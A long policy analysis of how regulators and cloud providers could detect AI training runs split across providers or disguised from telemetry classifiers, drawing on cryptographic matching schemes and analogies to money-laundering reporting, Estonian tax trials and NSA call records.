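Of the limits on record-keeping, a recording threshold at or near the reporting threshold hinders detection most, because the parts of a split run may never be recorded and so can't be compared. For a 10^26 reporting threshold, a recording threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 seems defensible, and the exact figure depends on how many customers providers find in that range. Lowering it to 10^23 would cover a run split into a thousand equal parts, far more than a developer is likely to manage under separate names, and would require keeping records on customers with bills of $200,000.

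Keeping providers' records entirely separate hurts detection nearly as much when a run uses more than one provider. Short retention mainly hurts detection of sequential runs, and it is hard to justify because the summary that must be kept is so small.

Providers can leave customers' code and data out of their records with almost no effect on the detection of split runs, since neither is needed to add up operations. Replacing names with identifiers in shared records also has little effect, provided that the same company gets the same identifier everywhere.

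Whether to collect personal details about owners is harder to decide. Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes each beneficial owner's aliases, place of birth, home address and government identification number. None of these is needed to calculate a total, so a scheme could ask for them only when a customer's speed or linked total raises suspicion. This would protect privacy considerably, because most customers above $2 million would never have to supply them. But by the time a provider asks, a front company may have finished its job and dissolved, so the scheme should at least record a company registration number when the customer first crosses the recording threshold.

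## Whether usage data can reveal disguised training

Any recording threshold a regulator sets will cover some customers who use a lot of computing for something other than training. Billing data shows the size of a job, but not whether it is training, serving a finished model or running a simulation. The argument that a few technical records are enough depends partly on using telemetry to distinguish these activities without reading the customer's code. Most of the evidence on whether this works when a customer tries to disguise a job dates from 2026.

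### From billing data to telemetry

Billing records alone give a rough first indication of what a customer is planning. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer who rents tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network is much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run.

Power readings show a repeating pattern during a large training run, because the chips compute together and then draw less power while they exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) put this cycle at about a second in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Utilization readings show how busy the chips are, and Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to keep them fairly evenly busy. Network data shows which machines are working on the same job and how the developer has divided the work among them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025)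 suggests measuring at network switches as well as at the chips.

Average usage readings are not enough to identify disguised training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) compared how much computing 286 configurations of non-training work did per byte moved on one type of chip. About 35% fell within the range typical of training, so the researchers built their classifier mainly around how readings change over time.

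They also argue that training's high energy use can't be hidden, because learning from a piece of text takes about three times as much computing as only processing it. This helps only if the overseer knows how much text the job processed, which a provider normally doesn't. Energy is also a poor measure of total computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a great deal of undeclared work could go undetected if the overseer has only power readings, but far less if it can also rerun the declared work.

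### The MIT Supercloud results

Earlier tests used jobs that nobody had tried to disguise. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes 3,430 labeled jobs from a university cluster, with more than 17,000 recordings from individual chips. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Weiss and others in which classifiers trained on this data distinguished AI jobs across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy.

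Heim and colleagues doubted that such results would carry over to frontier clusters. Researchers had mostly run the labeled jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. The tests covered few types and sizes of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

### Tests against disguised training

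Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were serving finished models. The other 185 were either idle machines or other work, such as simulation and rendering. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to hide what the chips were doing. Once a second they read nine signals that the chips already report, including power, temperature, utilization and memory use, which does not noticeably slow the customer's job. Their classifier was a random forest, a program that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees, each trained on labeled examples.

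The classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of 30-second windows of readings. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. When the researchers left one chip model out of the examples used to build the classifier and then tested it on that model, accuracy was above 99%. But many jobs had run on several chip models, so the examples probably included most of the test jobs, run on other hardware.

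Its performance against disguise depended on what each side knew:

| Disguised training | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Disguises that the classifier had learned from | 100% |
| Unfamiliar disguises, by someone who had not studied the classifier | 95.2% on average |
| All unfamiliar disguises | 92.2% on average |
| Unfamiliar disguises, by someone who had studied the classifier | 43–87% |
| Unfamiliar disguises spread over several chips | At least 99.6% |

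Rahman and Tajdari compare an evader who has studied the classifier to a developer who has infiltrated the regulator and stolen it. But they have released their own classifier, so if an overseer used it unchanged, any evader could study it without stealing it.

The result for several chips is the most relevant to a reportable run, which needs thousands of chips. It is encouraging, but the tests used at most eight chips in one server, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. The tests also left out services that answer many users at once, which are probably among the most common large jobs that a provider would need to distinguish from training.

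Rahman and Tajdari say that the case for detecting compute structuring "collapses" if customers can disguise training from their providers. This overstates how much Seferis and Fist depend on classification, since their Algorithm 1 flags any job that is large or fast enough, whatever kind of work it appears to be. If classification failed, the overseer would still have a list of the flagged jobs, but would need another way to tell hidden training from large jobs whose owners described them truthfully.

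### Meters that the operator does not control

A cloud provider can usually trust telemetry from its own machines, but a company that runs its own data center could falsify the readings, so some researchers measure electricity from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 other programs, and another 680 of disguised training. On models that were not in its training data, their classifier separated training, serving and other work with 97% accuracy.

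The detector identified at least 99% of training under three unfamiliar disguises. Under a fourth disguise, it identified between 48% and 88%, rising to at least 98% after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule for that disguise. They knew what the disguise was when they designed the rule, so the lower figures better indicate how the detector would handle a new disguise.

The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a developer would need from about 1.4 to more than three times as many chip-hours to finish the same training. A developer renting machines would be billed for the extra hours, which supports Seferis and Fist's point that disguise only adds to the chip-hour count.

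Classifiers made errors on new data even when the type of chip stayed the same. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers to new recordings from an H200. One missed a hidden training run. The other caught the hidden runs but also labeled every recording of a model reading users' prompts as training, though reading prompts is an ordinary part of serving a model. Heim and colleagues had feared this sort of failure.

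Kimpson tested a different approach, in which the operator declares its work, the overseer records what that work looks like, and a monitor raises an alarm at anything else. The monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes of training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the test is weak evidence about false alarms on a busy machine. An alarm also shows only that the work is undeclared, and undeclared work could be training or a harmless program that nobody listed. The method needs a complete set of recordings made under supervision, so it is probably better suited to a few inspected facilities than to a cloud whose customers change their jobs every day.

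Watching for longer may reduce both missed training runs and false alarms. Kimpson and two colleagues simulated a meter measuring a whole data center's power. From five minutes of readings, their detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It missed the hardest disguise to detect in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, it caught 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In a small training experiment, the same disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result. All the power readings were simulated, and Kimpson and colleagues had not checked their model of ordinary serving against real measurements. They also warn that other work with a regular cycle can set off the detector.

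### False alarms when hidden runs are rare

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if almost nobody is hiding a training run. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, of which 5 are hidden training runs. The classifier catches 95% of hidden runs and correctly clears 95% of other jobs. On average it flags

5 × 0.95 = 4.75 hidden runs

9,995 × 0.05 ≈ 500 innocent jobs

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. If the provider first uses its billing data to pick out the 200 jobs with enough computing to matter, and all five hidden runs are among them, the classifier still flags 4.75 hidden runs on average but fewer than 10 other jobs. About a third of the flags are then correct.

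The table repeats the calculation with rates from the 2026 tests.

| Detection rate and false-alarm rate | Right flags among 10,000 jobs | Right flags among 200 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5%, as in the example | 0.9% | 33% |
| 98.9% and 3.06%, Rahman and Tajdari's overall result | 1.6% | 45% |
| 43% and 3.06%, their hardest disguise | 0.7% | 26% |
| 87% and 0.1%, a day of simulated power readings | 30% | 96% |

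Reducing the number of jobs helps more than the improvement from the first row to the second. A low false-alarm rate also helps a lot, but the only rate that low comes from a simulation.

The middle two rows apply a false-alarm rate measured over 30 seconds to a whole job. There are 2,880 such periods in a day, so at 3.06% an innocent job would set off about 88 false alarms daily. A provider could filter out random errors by acting only on a persistent pattern of alarms, but an innocent job that looks like training all day would still be flagged. Rahman and Tajdari's figures don't show how common such jobs are. They may be more common among the 200 selected jobs than among all 10,000, because the selection favors large jobs on hardware suited to training.

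Even so, narrowing the list helps both enforcement and privacy, because the provider never has to analyze telemetry from the other 9,800 jobs. But the list must still include the pieces of a split run, a constraint that also applies to the recording threshold.

Heim and colleagues suggest a process along these lines, in which the provider lists the hardware configurations that could train a frontier model, checks the identity of customers who rent them, and asks what the customers intend to do. The provider then compares the answers with the classifier's results and follows up where they conflict or the result is unclear. A flag that is right a third of the time justifies asking a customer a question, but not imposing a penalty.

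Someone also has to decide how suspicious a job must look before the classifier flags it. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs, while a provider would rather miss some runs than bother legitimate customers. If providers run the classifiers, the regulator should therefore set this cutoff or at least audit it.

### What telemetry reveals about customers

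Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving because the classifier never receives a customer's model, training data or settings. But an analyst may be able to infer more from the readings than the provider collects directly. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered a neural network's architecture and parameters from physical signals, and others in which researchers reconstructed users' text from traces of which parts of a model were active. Kimpson and colleagues cite cases in which power and energy counters revealed a model's design to another program on the same machine.

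Some of these studies used much more detailed signals than nine readings taken a second apart. Rahman and Tajdari do not report testing what an analyst could learn from their readings, so Heim and colleagues' caution about chip-level data still applies. An AI company may regard its model's architecture as a trade secret, and a leak could harm the company even if the readings contained no personal information.

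The tests suggest that providers could collect less data without losing much accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector did almost as well after they cut the number of measurements per second by a factor of 256. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point when they used 5 seconds of readings instead of 30. A provider could take short samples, run the classifier itself and keep only the result, except for flagged jobs, where it would also save the readings in case the customer disputes the finding. Heim and colleagues also propose that providers explain in their terms of service how they collect, store and use such data.

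### What a training label leaves open

The distinction these classifiers draw between training and serving may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two may look more alike as their methods converge.

A correct label also omits much of what a regulator might want to know. Heim and colleagues say that a provider can't currently check which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing code or data. If a customer split a training run between two providers, each provider could correctly label its job as training without learning that both jobs were training the same model.

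## Whether providers can match customers without pooling their records

Two providers that each host half of a training run need a way to discover that they share a customer. They could send their records to a central file, and Seferis and Fist have this in mind when they suggest reporting under customer identifiers. Egan and Heim suggest cryptographic matching, in which providers compute a joint answer while each keeps its own records secret. Heim and colleagues list privacy-preserving verification among the technical problems that compute oversight still has to solve. Trials in banking and taxation give some idea of how much such methods reduce speed and accuracy, though none used compute records.

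### One flag from three providers

Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^25 operations at provider A, 3 × 10^25 at provider B and 5 × 10^25 at provider C, and the reporting threshold is 10^26. A minimal scheme could work in four steps:

1. Each provider checks the company's identity and reduces it to an agreed identifier, such as a company registration number.
2. The providers run a private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that shows which identifiers their lists have in common and nothing about the rest.
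3. For each shared customer, they run a secure sum, which adds the providers' figures without showing any of those figures to anyone else.
4. A secure comparison tells the regulator whether the sum has reached the threshold.

Secret sharing is one way to build a secure sum. Each provider splits its figure into three random-looking parts and sends one part to each of three servers run by different organizations. Figures in the table are in units of 10^25 operations, and every addition keeps only the last two digits.

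| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 61 | 27 | 16 | 4 |
| Provider B | 35 | 80 | 88 | 3 |
| Provider C | 12 | 44 | 49 | 5 |
| Sum of the column | 8 | 51 | 53 | 12 |

Server 1 sees 61, 35 and 12, which reveal nothing about the true figures because each provider chose its parts at random. Getting the answer, 12, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, requires combining all three column sums. The servers can also compare the total with the threshold while it is still in parts. The regulator then receives only the company's identifier and a single flag. A central file would have given the regulator three usage records for this company and the records of every other customer on the providers' lists.

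The scheme can still leak information. Private set intersection reveals to competitors which customers they share, and a customer negotiating prices may not want them to know. The servers can prevent this by matching the identifiers in secret too. The flag should go only to the regulator, because provider A could use it to work out that its competitors had sold the company at least 6 × 10^25 operations.

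Secret matching makes a low recording threshold easier to defend. Providers could enter every customer above 10^24 operations, and nobody else would see the entries of customers whose totals stayed small. But providers would still have to identify all of these customers and keep their usage records long enough to include the early jobs of a sequential run.

Cryptographic methods cannot verify that a provider's figures are true. A provider that wanted to protect a large customer could enter 1 instead of 5, which would lower the total from 12 to 8. The regulator would therefore need the power to audit entries against the provider's bills.

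### Identifiers that do not match

This kind of matching is exact, so one wrong digit makes a customer look like two customers. In the example, an error at any of the three providers hides the run, because the two remaining figures add up to only 7, 8 or 9. If 2% of entries contained an error, about 6% of runs like this one would go undetected. For runs split into ten equal parts that together only just reach the threshold, about 18% would go undetected.

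A lower threshold for investigation helps with such errors. If the regulator investigates at 5 × 10^25 operations, matching records from any two of the three providers are enough to raise a flag. Approximate name matching would also catch more errors, but it would sometimes link two unrelated companies with similar names and lead the regulator to investigate both.

Honest customers can cause mismatches too. A multinational might rent from provider A through its American parent and from provider B through an Irish subsidiary, which have different registration numbers. *Project Aurora* (2023), a Bank for International Settlements study of money laundering, recommends linking data about companies with the legal entity identifier (LEI), an international 20-character code. Its two check digits catch most typing errors, and public LEI records can name a company's parent. Many companies have no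 LEI, but a regulator could require one from any customer above the recording threshold. The fee would be trivial for a company spending $2 million on computing.

### Why hashing the identifiers is not enough

A provider could try to protect its customer list by hashing the identifiers. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length code that nobody can directly convert back. The same identifier always gives the same code, so providers could compare codes instead of names.

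But company numbers are easy to guess. An eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them within minutes and match the results to the codes on the list. Company registers are often public, so an attacker may not need to try every number. Adding a secret key to the hash keeps outsiders from doing this, but every provider has to hold the key, and the list is supposed to be secret from competing providers.

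One common form of private set intersection solves this by giving each provider its own key. Providers A and B convert an identifier into the same number h. A raises h to a secret power a and sends the result to B, which raises it to its own secret power b. B does the same in the other direction. The order makes no difference:

(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a

A customer on both lists therefore produces the same final number twice. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime, which makes it impractical to recover a or b from the numbers exchanged. Neither provider can test guesses about the other's customers on its own, because each test requires the other's key.

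A dishonest provider could still enter the whole company register as its customer list and learn which companies its competitor serves. Limiting the length of lists would help, as would requiring proof that each listed company is a customer.

Seferis and Fist describe reports filed under customer identifiers as "anonymized", which is too strong if the identifier is a registration number or a simple hash of one. BIS uses the term "pseudonymization" for replacing identifying details with a code, and warns that someone with the right outside information may be able to trace the code back. Even encrypted personal data may count only as pseudonymous, because anyone with the key can decrypt it.

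### Different companies with one owner

Even perfect matching of registration numbers fails if the developer in the example places each job through a different company. The result is then three separate customers with totals of 4, 3 and 5, and the providers would have to match beneficial owners to add those totals together.

Owners are harder to match than companies because people have no worldwide registration number. They renew passports, move house and spell their names differently in different alphabets. A company can also have several beneficial owners, and up to four could qualify by shareholding alone under the US Treasury's definition. Each provider would have to enter all of them, and the scheme would join any two companies with an owner in common, so an investor with 25% of two unrelated AI start-ups would make them look like one customer.

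The ownership register kept by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) would do little to help providers check what customers say. Since the exemption of March 2025, only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States have to report to it, and they don't have to name American owners. Even the original register would have been of limited use to cloud companies, because the law opened it to authorities and, with the customer's consent, to banks. Providers would need another source, such as foreign company registers or customer documents they could check themselves.

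Matching owners limits what the regulator receives to a single flag, but it makes providers collect more, since each has to store the personal details of several people for every company it enters. Providers have to do this before anyone suspects those companies, because the combined total that would justify suspicion can't be calculated until the owners are matched.

Providers would collect less of this data if they asked customers who owns them only when a customer's total computing or rate of computing is high. The three jobs in the example would trigger that request if each ran for 100 days, because even the smallest would run at about three times Seferis and Fist's rate limit. Slower parallel jobs would not trigger it.

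### Speed and control in the Estonian VAT trial

Estonia tested a similar design on a much larger set of records. In *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection*, Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues describe a prototype they built after a dispute over value-added tax (VAT). The tax board estimated that Estonia was losing more than €220 million a year in unpaid VAT, partly because companies failed to declare sales to one another. In 2013 parliament passed a law that would have made companies report their transactions with any partner they traded more than €1,000 with in a month. The president blocked it, objecting in part to a database containing almost all of the country's business secrets.

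In the proposed system, each company would split its invoice data into secret shares and send them to three servers, hosted by the tax board, the Estonian Traders Association and a state agency that runs official registers. The servers would match companies by registry code and compare the sales one company reported making to another with the purchases the other reported. The tax board would see only risk scores, and could then ask for the records of companies with high scores.

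Bogdanov and colleagues tested the prototype on generated data for up to 2,000 companies. From these tests, they estimated that it could process a month of Estonian data, 50 million transactions from 80,000 companies, in ten days on hardware costing about €20,000. The tax board was then processing VAT returns in three days. The team thought better algorithms and hardware could make the system ten times faster. However, its members worked for or with Cybernetica, the company behind the software, and the ten-day estimate is a long extrapolation from the tests.

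Speed would matter much less for compute records. Ten days for 50 million transactions is about 58 per second. If ten providers each entered 10,000 customers, that rate would process all 100,000 entries in about half an hour. This is only a rough guide, because adding up compute is a different calculation from checking invoices, but even a run a hundred times longer would be fast enough for a monthly check.

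The Estonian prototype's hosts included a traders' association, which had a reason to protect companies' secrets, and the tax board, which had a legal duty to do so. A similar mix would suit a compute scheme, which could use the regulator, an industry body and an independent agency. The hosts could also block suspicious queries. Otherwise, someone who received the results could work out the hidden total by repeatedly changing one entry and watching when a flag appeared. However, the prototype relied on hosts to follow the agreed procedure, and hosts that secretly combined their shares could read everything.

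The tax board accepted that the security was better than existing technology could offer, but its risk analysts objected that all three hosts would have to know and agree on the algorithms, which the board had until then kept to itself. A compute regulator might mind this less if the algorithm simply compared a sum with a published threshold. It would have the same objection, though, if it wanted to keep its trigger for investigation secret so that developers couldn't stay just below it.

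Estonia eventually chose an unencrypted system. The president did not block a revised law that gave companies more time to prepare and resolved other concerns, and the tax board kept developing an ordinary database. The episode is therefore weak evidence that governments need encrypted matching to get a reporting law accepted.

Officials later used the same software on real records. *Students and Taxes* (2016) describes a large-scale statistical study that linked Estonian tax payments with higher-education records in 2015 to see whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time. This answers one doubt about the VAT trial, since the data came from two government bodies and were not generated for a test. But the researchers wanted correlations across a population, while a compute regulator would want to use the scheme to identify one company.

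### How much detection survives encryption

BIS's Project Aurora gives the clearest figures for the trade-off between privacy and detection, although its data were all synthetic. The project simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, using 29 financial institutions in six countries. It then added money-laundering schemes, including "smurfing", or splitting deposits, which compute structuring is named after.

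The project compared fixed rules with several machine-learning models and gave each a different view of the payments. In the privacy-protected tests, institutions encrypted account identifiers and added random noise to transaction data before pooling them. One arrangement instead used federated learning, in which each institution trains a common detection model on its own transaction data and shares only the model updates.

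| What the detection system could use | Launderers found |
|---|---|
| One institution's data, with fixed rules | Up to 25% |
| One institution's data, with machine learning | More than twice as many as the fixed rules |
| All institutions' data across borders, unprotected | About 80% |
| Protected data pooled across borders | About 75% |
| Protected data pooled within each country | About 60% |
| Protected national pools, with federated learning between countries | About 70% |
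| Federated learning only, with no pooled transactions | Slightly below 70% |

Protecting the data reduced detection by only about five percentage points in the cross-border test. BIS also reports that this arrangement found three times as many launderers as isolated monitoring with fixed rules and raised 80% fewer false alarms. That comparison overstates the benefit of sharing because the arrangement also replaced fixed rules with machine learning, which more than doubled the proportion of launderers found even without sharing.

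Federated learning can help institutions detect money laundering without sharing customer records, but that result doesn't carry over to split training runs. BIS found that it helped each institution spot launderers among its own customers but could miss the links between them. It also reduced false alarms by only 40%. Three compute providers could use federated learning to build a better classifier of training jobs, but none of them would learn that their figures of 4, 3 and 5 belonged to one customer.

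Random noise is also less useful for compute. It works well for finding patterns across many people, because errors in individual records tend to cancel out. A compute regulator would be adding perhaps three figures to get one customer's total. Noise large enough to hide whether a provider sold 3 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25 operations could easily put that total on the wrong side of the threshold.

Some of Aurora's technical difficulties would be smaller for compute providers. The project first tried to encrypt all the data with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it, but the encrypted transactions were too large to handle. A list of large compute customers would be far smaller than Aurora's transaction data. BIS did not test private set intersection or secure multi-party computation, the family of methods that includes secure sums, so Aurora's results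 do not directly show how well the design described above would work.

Its synthetic data also left out the problem most likely to defeat that design, which is inconsistent or incomplete records. Every institution used the same data fields, and no entries were missing. The simulated launderers finished within 14 days, whereas a sequential training run may last more than a year, long enough for a customer to change its name or address. BIS recognized that it would need real data to find out whether the methods were practical. Its *Project Aurora* page, last updated in July 2025, describes a second phase that aims to produce real-world trials. The page also invited case studies for a workshop that October.

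### What EU law did to joint monitoring

In July 2020, five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to jointly monitor real customers' payments for unusual patterns that no single bank could see. Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking’s transaction monitoring utility gets green light* reports that the banks together handled 9.8 billion payments a year. TMNL said it used pseudonyms and monitored only corporate clients, according to Privacy Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken*. It was therefore closer to the central file that Seferis and Fist propose than to a secure sum.

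The banks started before the law was settled, expecting an amendment to Dutch law that would allow collective monitoring (Ropes & Gray, *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*, 2020). The EU then adopted its own anti-money-laundering regulation, and in July 2024 the banks decided to wind TMNL down because its model was incompatible with the new rules (O'Donoghue, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*, 2024). They planned to explore a different model that would comply.

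Article 75 of the regulation allows banks to form partnerships for sharing information. But Bank of Cyprus' *EU Article 75* explains that they may exchange data only about customers who are already under suspicion or present a higher risk, and that supervisors must approve each partnership in advance. These rules suit an investigation in which one bank has noticed something odd and wants to ask the others, but not a search for activity that looks ordinary at every bank.

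A compute law that copied Article 75 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation would have the same gap. It could miss a split training run because each part may look ordinary to its provider. The EU regulation covers banks and other businesses with anti-money-laundering duties, so it doesn't itself prevent cloud companies from comparing compute records. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether providers may match customers whom nobody suspects.

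Compute providers would have a better case than the Dutch banks did. TMNL, the banks' joint monitoring venture, analyzed billions of payments, while a compute scheme would need one total for each large customer, and most of those customers would be companies. That case would weaken if providers matched beneficial owners, because the records would then concern identifiable people.

Encrypted matching might help if lawmakers accepted that providers disclose nothing until a customer's total raises a flag. The legal position is unclear. The developers of Sharemind, the software used in Estonia, said in a presentation that the country's data protection agency decided in January 2014 that the system protected data so well that the Personal Data Protection Act didn't apply. This is the developers' own account, and the decision predates the GDPR. BIS wrote in 2023 that the law still needed to clarify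 how to classify protected data. In July 2026 the EDPB, the EU's data protection board, announced that it was working with the new Anti-Money Laundering Authority on joint guidelines for partnerships under Article 75. The guidelines will concern financial crime, but they may show how much weight European regulators give to encryption when companies want to compare customers they don't yet suspect.

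## What mass reporting and account linking have caught in practice

Lawmakers can more easily justify matching the records of customers nobody suspects if the matching catches people. No government has run a compute-record scheme, so the evidence must come from elsewhere. American banks have reported large cash transactions since the 1970s, and US intelligence agencies collected telephone records in bulk for more than a decade. More recently, the AI company Anthropic traced thousands of fraudulent accounts to a few organizations. In all three cases, investigators were looking for a few people among many, often in records that looked ordinary individually.

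### Cash reports and the crime of structuring

American banks, casinos and money-transfer firms must send FinCEN a currency transaction report when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a day. The report identifies the person who handled the cash and the person or business it was for. The Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office, puts the equivalent threshold in 2023 at about $72,880. A fixed threshold therefore covers more ordinary business every year, much as Ball expects a fixed compute threshold to cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper.

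Breaking up a transaction to avoid the report is a separate federal crime called structuring, even if the money was earned legally. Since 1987, a bank has also had to add up a day's cash transactions across all its branches if it knows they are by or for the same person. The rule doesn't require a bank to add up deposits over several days or count deposits at other banks.

Banks differ over how much information this rule requires. One large bank told GAO that it records who makes a cash transaction of $500 or more, in case later transactions that day push the total over $10,000. Another representative said many banks record this for every transaction. Three other large banks don't collect it for transactions below $10,000. These banks share a reporting threshold but use very different recording thresholds. A law that required compute providers to add up split runs, without setting a recording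 threshold, would probably produce the same mix of excessive collection and gaps.

In 1992, Congress authorized another kind of report, the suspicious-activity report, which a bank files when it suspects a crime, even if the transactions are well below $10,000. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million of these in fiscal year 2024, compared with 20.5 million cash reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025).

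Suspicious-activity reports are the main tool against structuring. Institutions used them to report more than 900,000 instances of structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Unlike a cash report, which depends only on the amount, a suspicious-activity report depends on a bank noticing something odd for that customer. For example, a customer may ask to deposit $12,000, learn about the paperwork and deposit $6,000 instead.

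Some of these customers just want privacy. Bank representatives told GAO that people who seem uncomfortable giving personal details sometimes cancel a large transaction or split it up. The bank must then file a report with the customer's details and a description of the behavior, so the customer's attempt to keep information from the government leads the bank to send more.

The developer laws now in force don't require anything comparable from compute providers. If a provider's sales staff saw a customer halve an order after learning about a compute threshold, the provider would have no duty under those laws to tell anyone. Adding such a duty would require little new data, but it would work best for large contracts, where someone at the provider has met the customer.

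### What investigators get from the reports

Law enforcement agencies open few of the cash reports that institutions file. Institutions filed more than 167 million between fiscal years 2014 and 2023, and agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal in that period. Several agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. Counting both the portal and those systems, GAO found that in 2023 agencies opened less than 3% of the reports filed over the ten years.

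These percentages are a rough measure of use. An investigator can read important details in a list of search results without opening the report, and can also download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them. GAO's figures also leave out intelligence agencies. But only a very large undercount would change the conclusion that most cash reports are never used.

GAO surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access to cash reports, and 60% responded. It estimated that 96% of agencies had used the reports in the previous three years and that 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. Investigators mostly search the reports for someone they already suspect. An estimated 91% of agencies used them at least occasionally to develop leads in existing investigations, compared with 67% that used them to identify the need for a new one.

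Few agencies track what happens after a cash report is filed. The criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does, and it told GAO that about 35 of its cases a year began with a cash report from 2020 to 2022. Institutions filed an average of 18 million cash reports a year over a slightly longer period, so the branch opened roughly one case for every half a million reports. Other agencies presumably opened cases from these reports too, but nobody counted them.

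More recent IRS figures look better, though critics use them to argue that the system doesn't work. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, reports that 11.7% of IRS criminal investigations began with a suspicious-activity report and 9.2% with a cash report, and calls this the fourth consecutive year of decline. These percentages exclude investigations that began another way and later relied on bank reports. Most agencies told GAO they use the reports in this way.

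Cash reports also overlap with other records. GAO estimated that 90% of agencies could have used suspicious-activity reports in place of cash reports, and that 64% could have done so with similar efficiency. For ordinary bank records, the figures were 91% and 51%. This supports leaving most records with the companies that create them, provided that investigators can get them quickly and already have a name to look for.

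Cash reports may help even when nobody reads them. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed said criminals change their behavior to avoid the reports, and many thought this made them easier to catch in other ways, including through suspicious-activity reports about structuring. This is plausible, but GAO reports no measurement of the effect, which also depends on banks watching for the changed behavior. If a compute threshold had no monitoring below it, developers would have the same reason to split a run but would be unlikely to be noticed.

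The cost of the system is also in dispute. GAO used FinCEN's estimates to calculate that a cash report costs about $3.40 to file, or $71 million for the 20.9 million reports filed in 2023. Several banks and credit unions gave higher figures, from $10 to $81 per report, mainly because their staff review reports before filing. Even at $10 each, the 2023 total would be $209 million. Another GAO report, *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), said that the government needed better information on how effective its work in this area is.

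### Which parts of a report investigators use

GAO also asked agencies which parts of the form they used. People proposing compute records have had to work out by reasoning which fields would be used. An estimated 94% of agencies used account numbers at least occasionally, and 85% used locations. But about 60% rarely or never used the customer's gender, which banks filled in on 77% of forms, and about 75% rarely or never used the industry code. FinCEN had added such fields because law enforcement said they would be useful for searches.

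This is good evidence for a short list of fields built around identifiers. It also suggests that a regulator should check after a few years which fields investigators use, since investigators' own predictions were poor.

Combining more transactions in a report did not always make it more useful. One large bank described cash reports with more than 750 parties. Officials at two federal agencies said that large combined reports can mix unrelated transactions and make the money hard to trace. Agencies opened 52% of reports with more than 50 parties in 2023, compared with 2.3% of all reports, but GAO warns that this may only be because reports with more names match more searches. A compute total that combined customers on weak evidence would create a similar problem, because the regulator would have a large total but could not reliably tell whose compute it included.

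GAO recommended that FinCEN drop burdensome fields that agencies seldom use, clarify the rules for adding up transactions, set performance goals for cash reports and reduce the number of reports that go unopened. FinCEN agreed. One way to reduce the number is to raise the reporting threshold, and GAO calculated that a $20,000 threshold would have cut filings by 65% in 2023. But an estimated 76% of law enforcement agencies thought a higher threshold would hurt their work, and IRS investigators said it would do serious damage.

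The size of a cash transaction is a weak guide to its value as evidence. In 2023 agencies opened just over 3.4% of the reports for more than $50,000 and about 2.2% of the smaller ones. Compute thresholds have an advantage over cash thresholds because the amount of training compute is what developers are legally required to report, while a large cash deposit is usually lawful and is little evidence of crime.

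### Telephone records in bulk

Banks report only transactions above a certain size or behavior they find suspicious, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies. The records included the numbers involved and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. A court that oversees intelligence work approved the program from 2006 under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, and the public learned of it through Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013.

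Medine (2014), then chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, described the program to Congress in *Statement of David Medine*. The NSA held the records in a central database, and analysts could search it only from an approved "seed", a number that one of 22 officials had reasonable grounds to associate with terrorism. From the seed, they could follow calls through three steps, or "hops": to everyone who had been in contact with that number, to those people's contacts, and to the contacts of those contacts.

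Three hops can cover a great many people. If everyone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one seed would lead to

100 + 100² + 100³ = 1,010,100 numbers

People's contacts overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but nearly everyone counted would have nothing to do with terrorism. From 2012 the NSA also ran these searches automatically and stored the results for all approved seeds separately.

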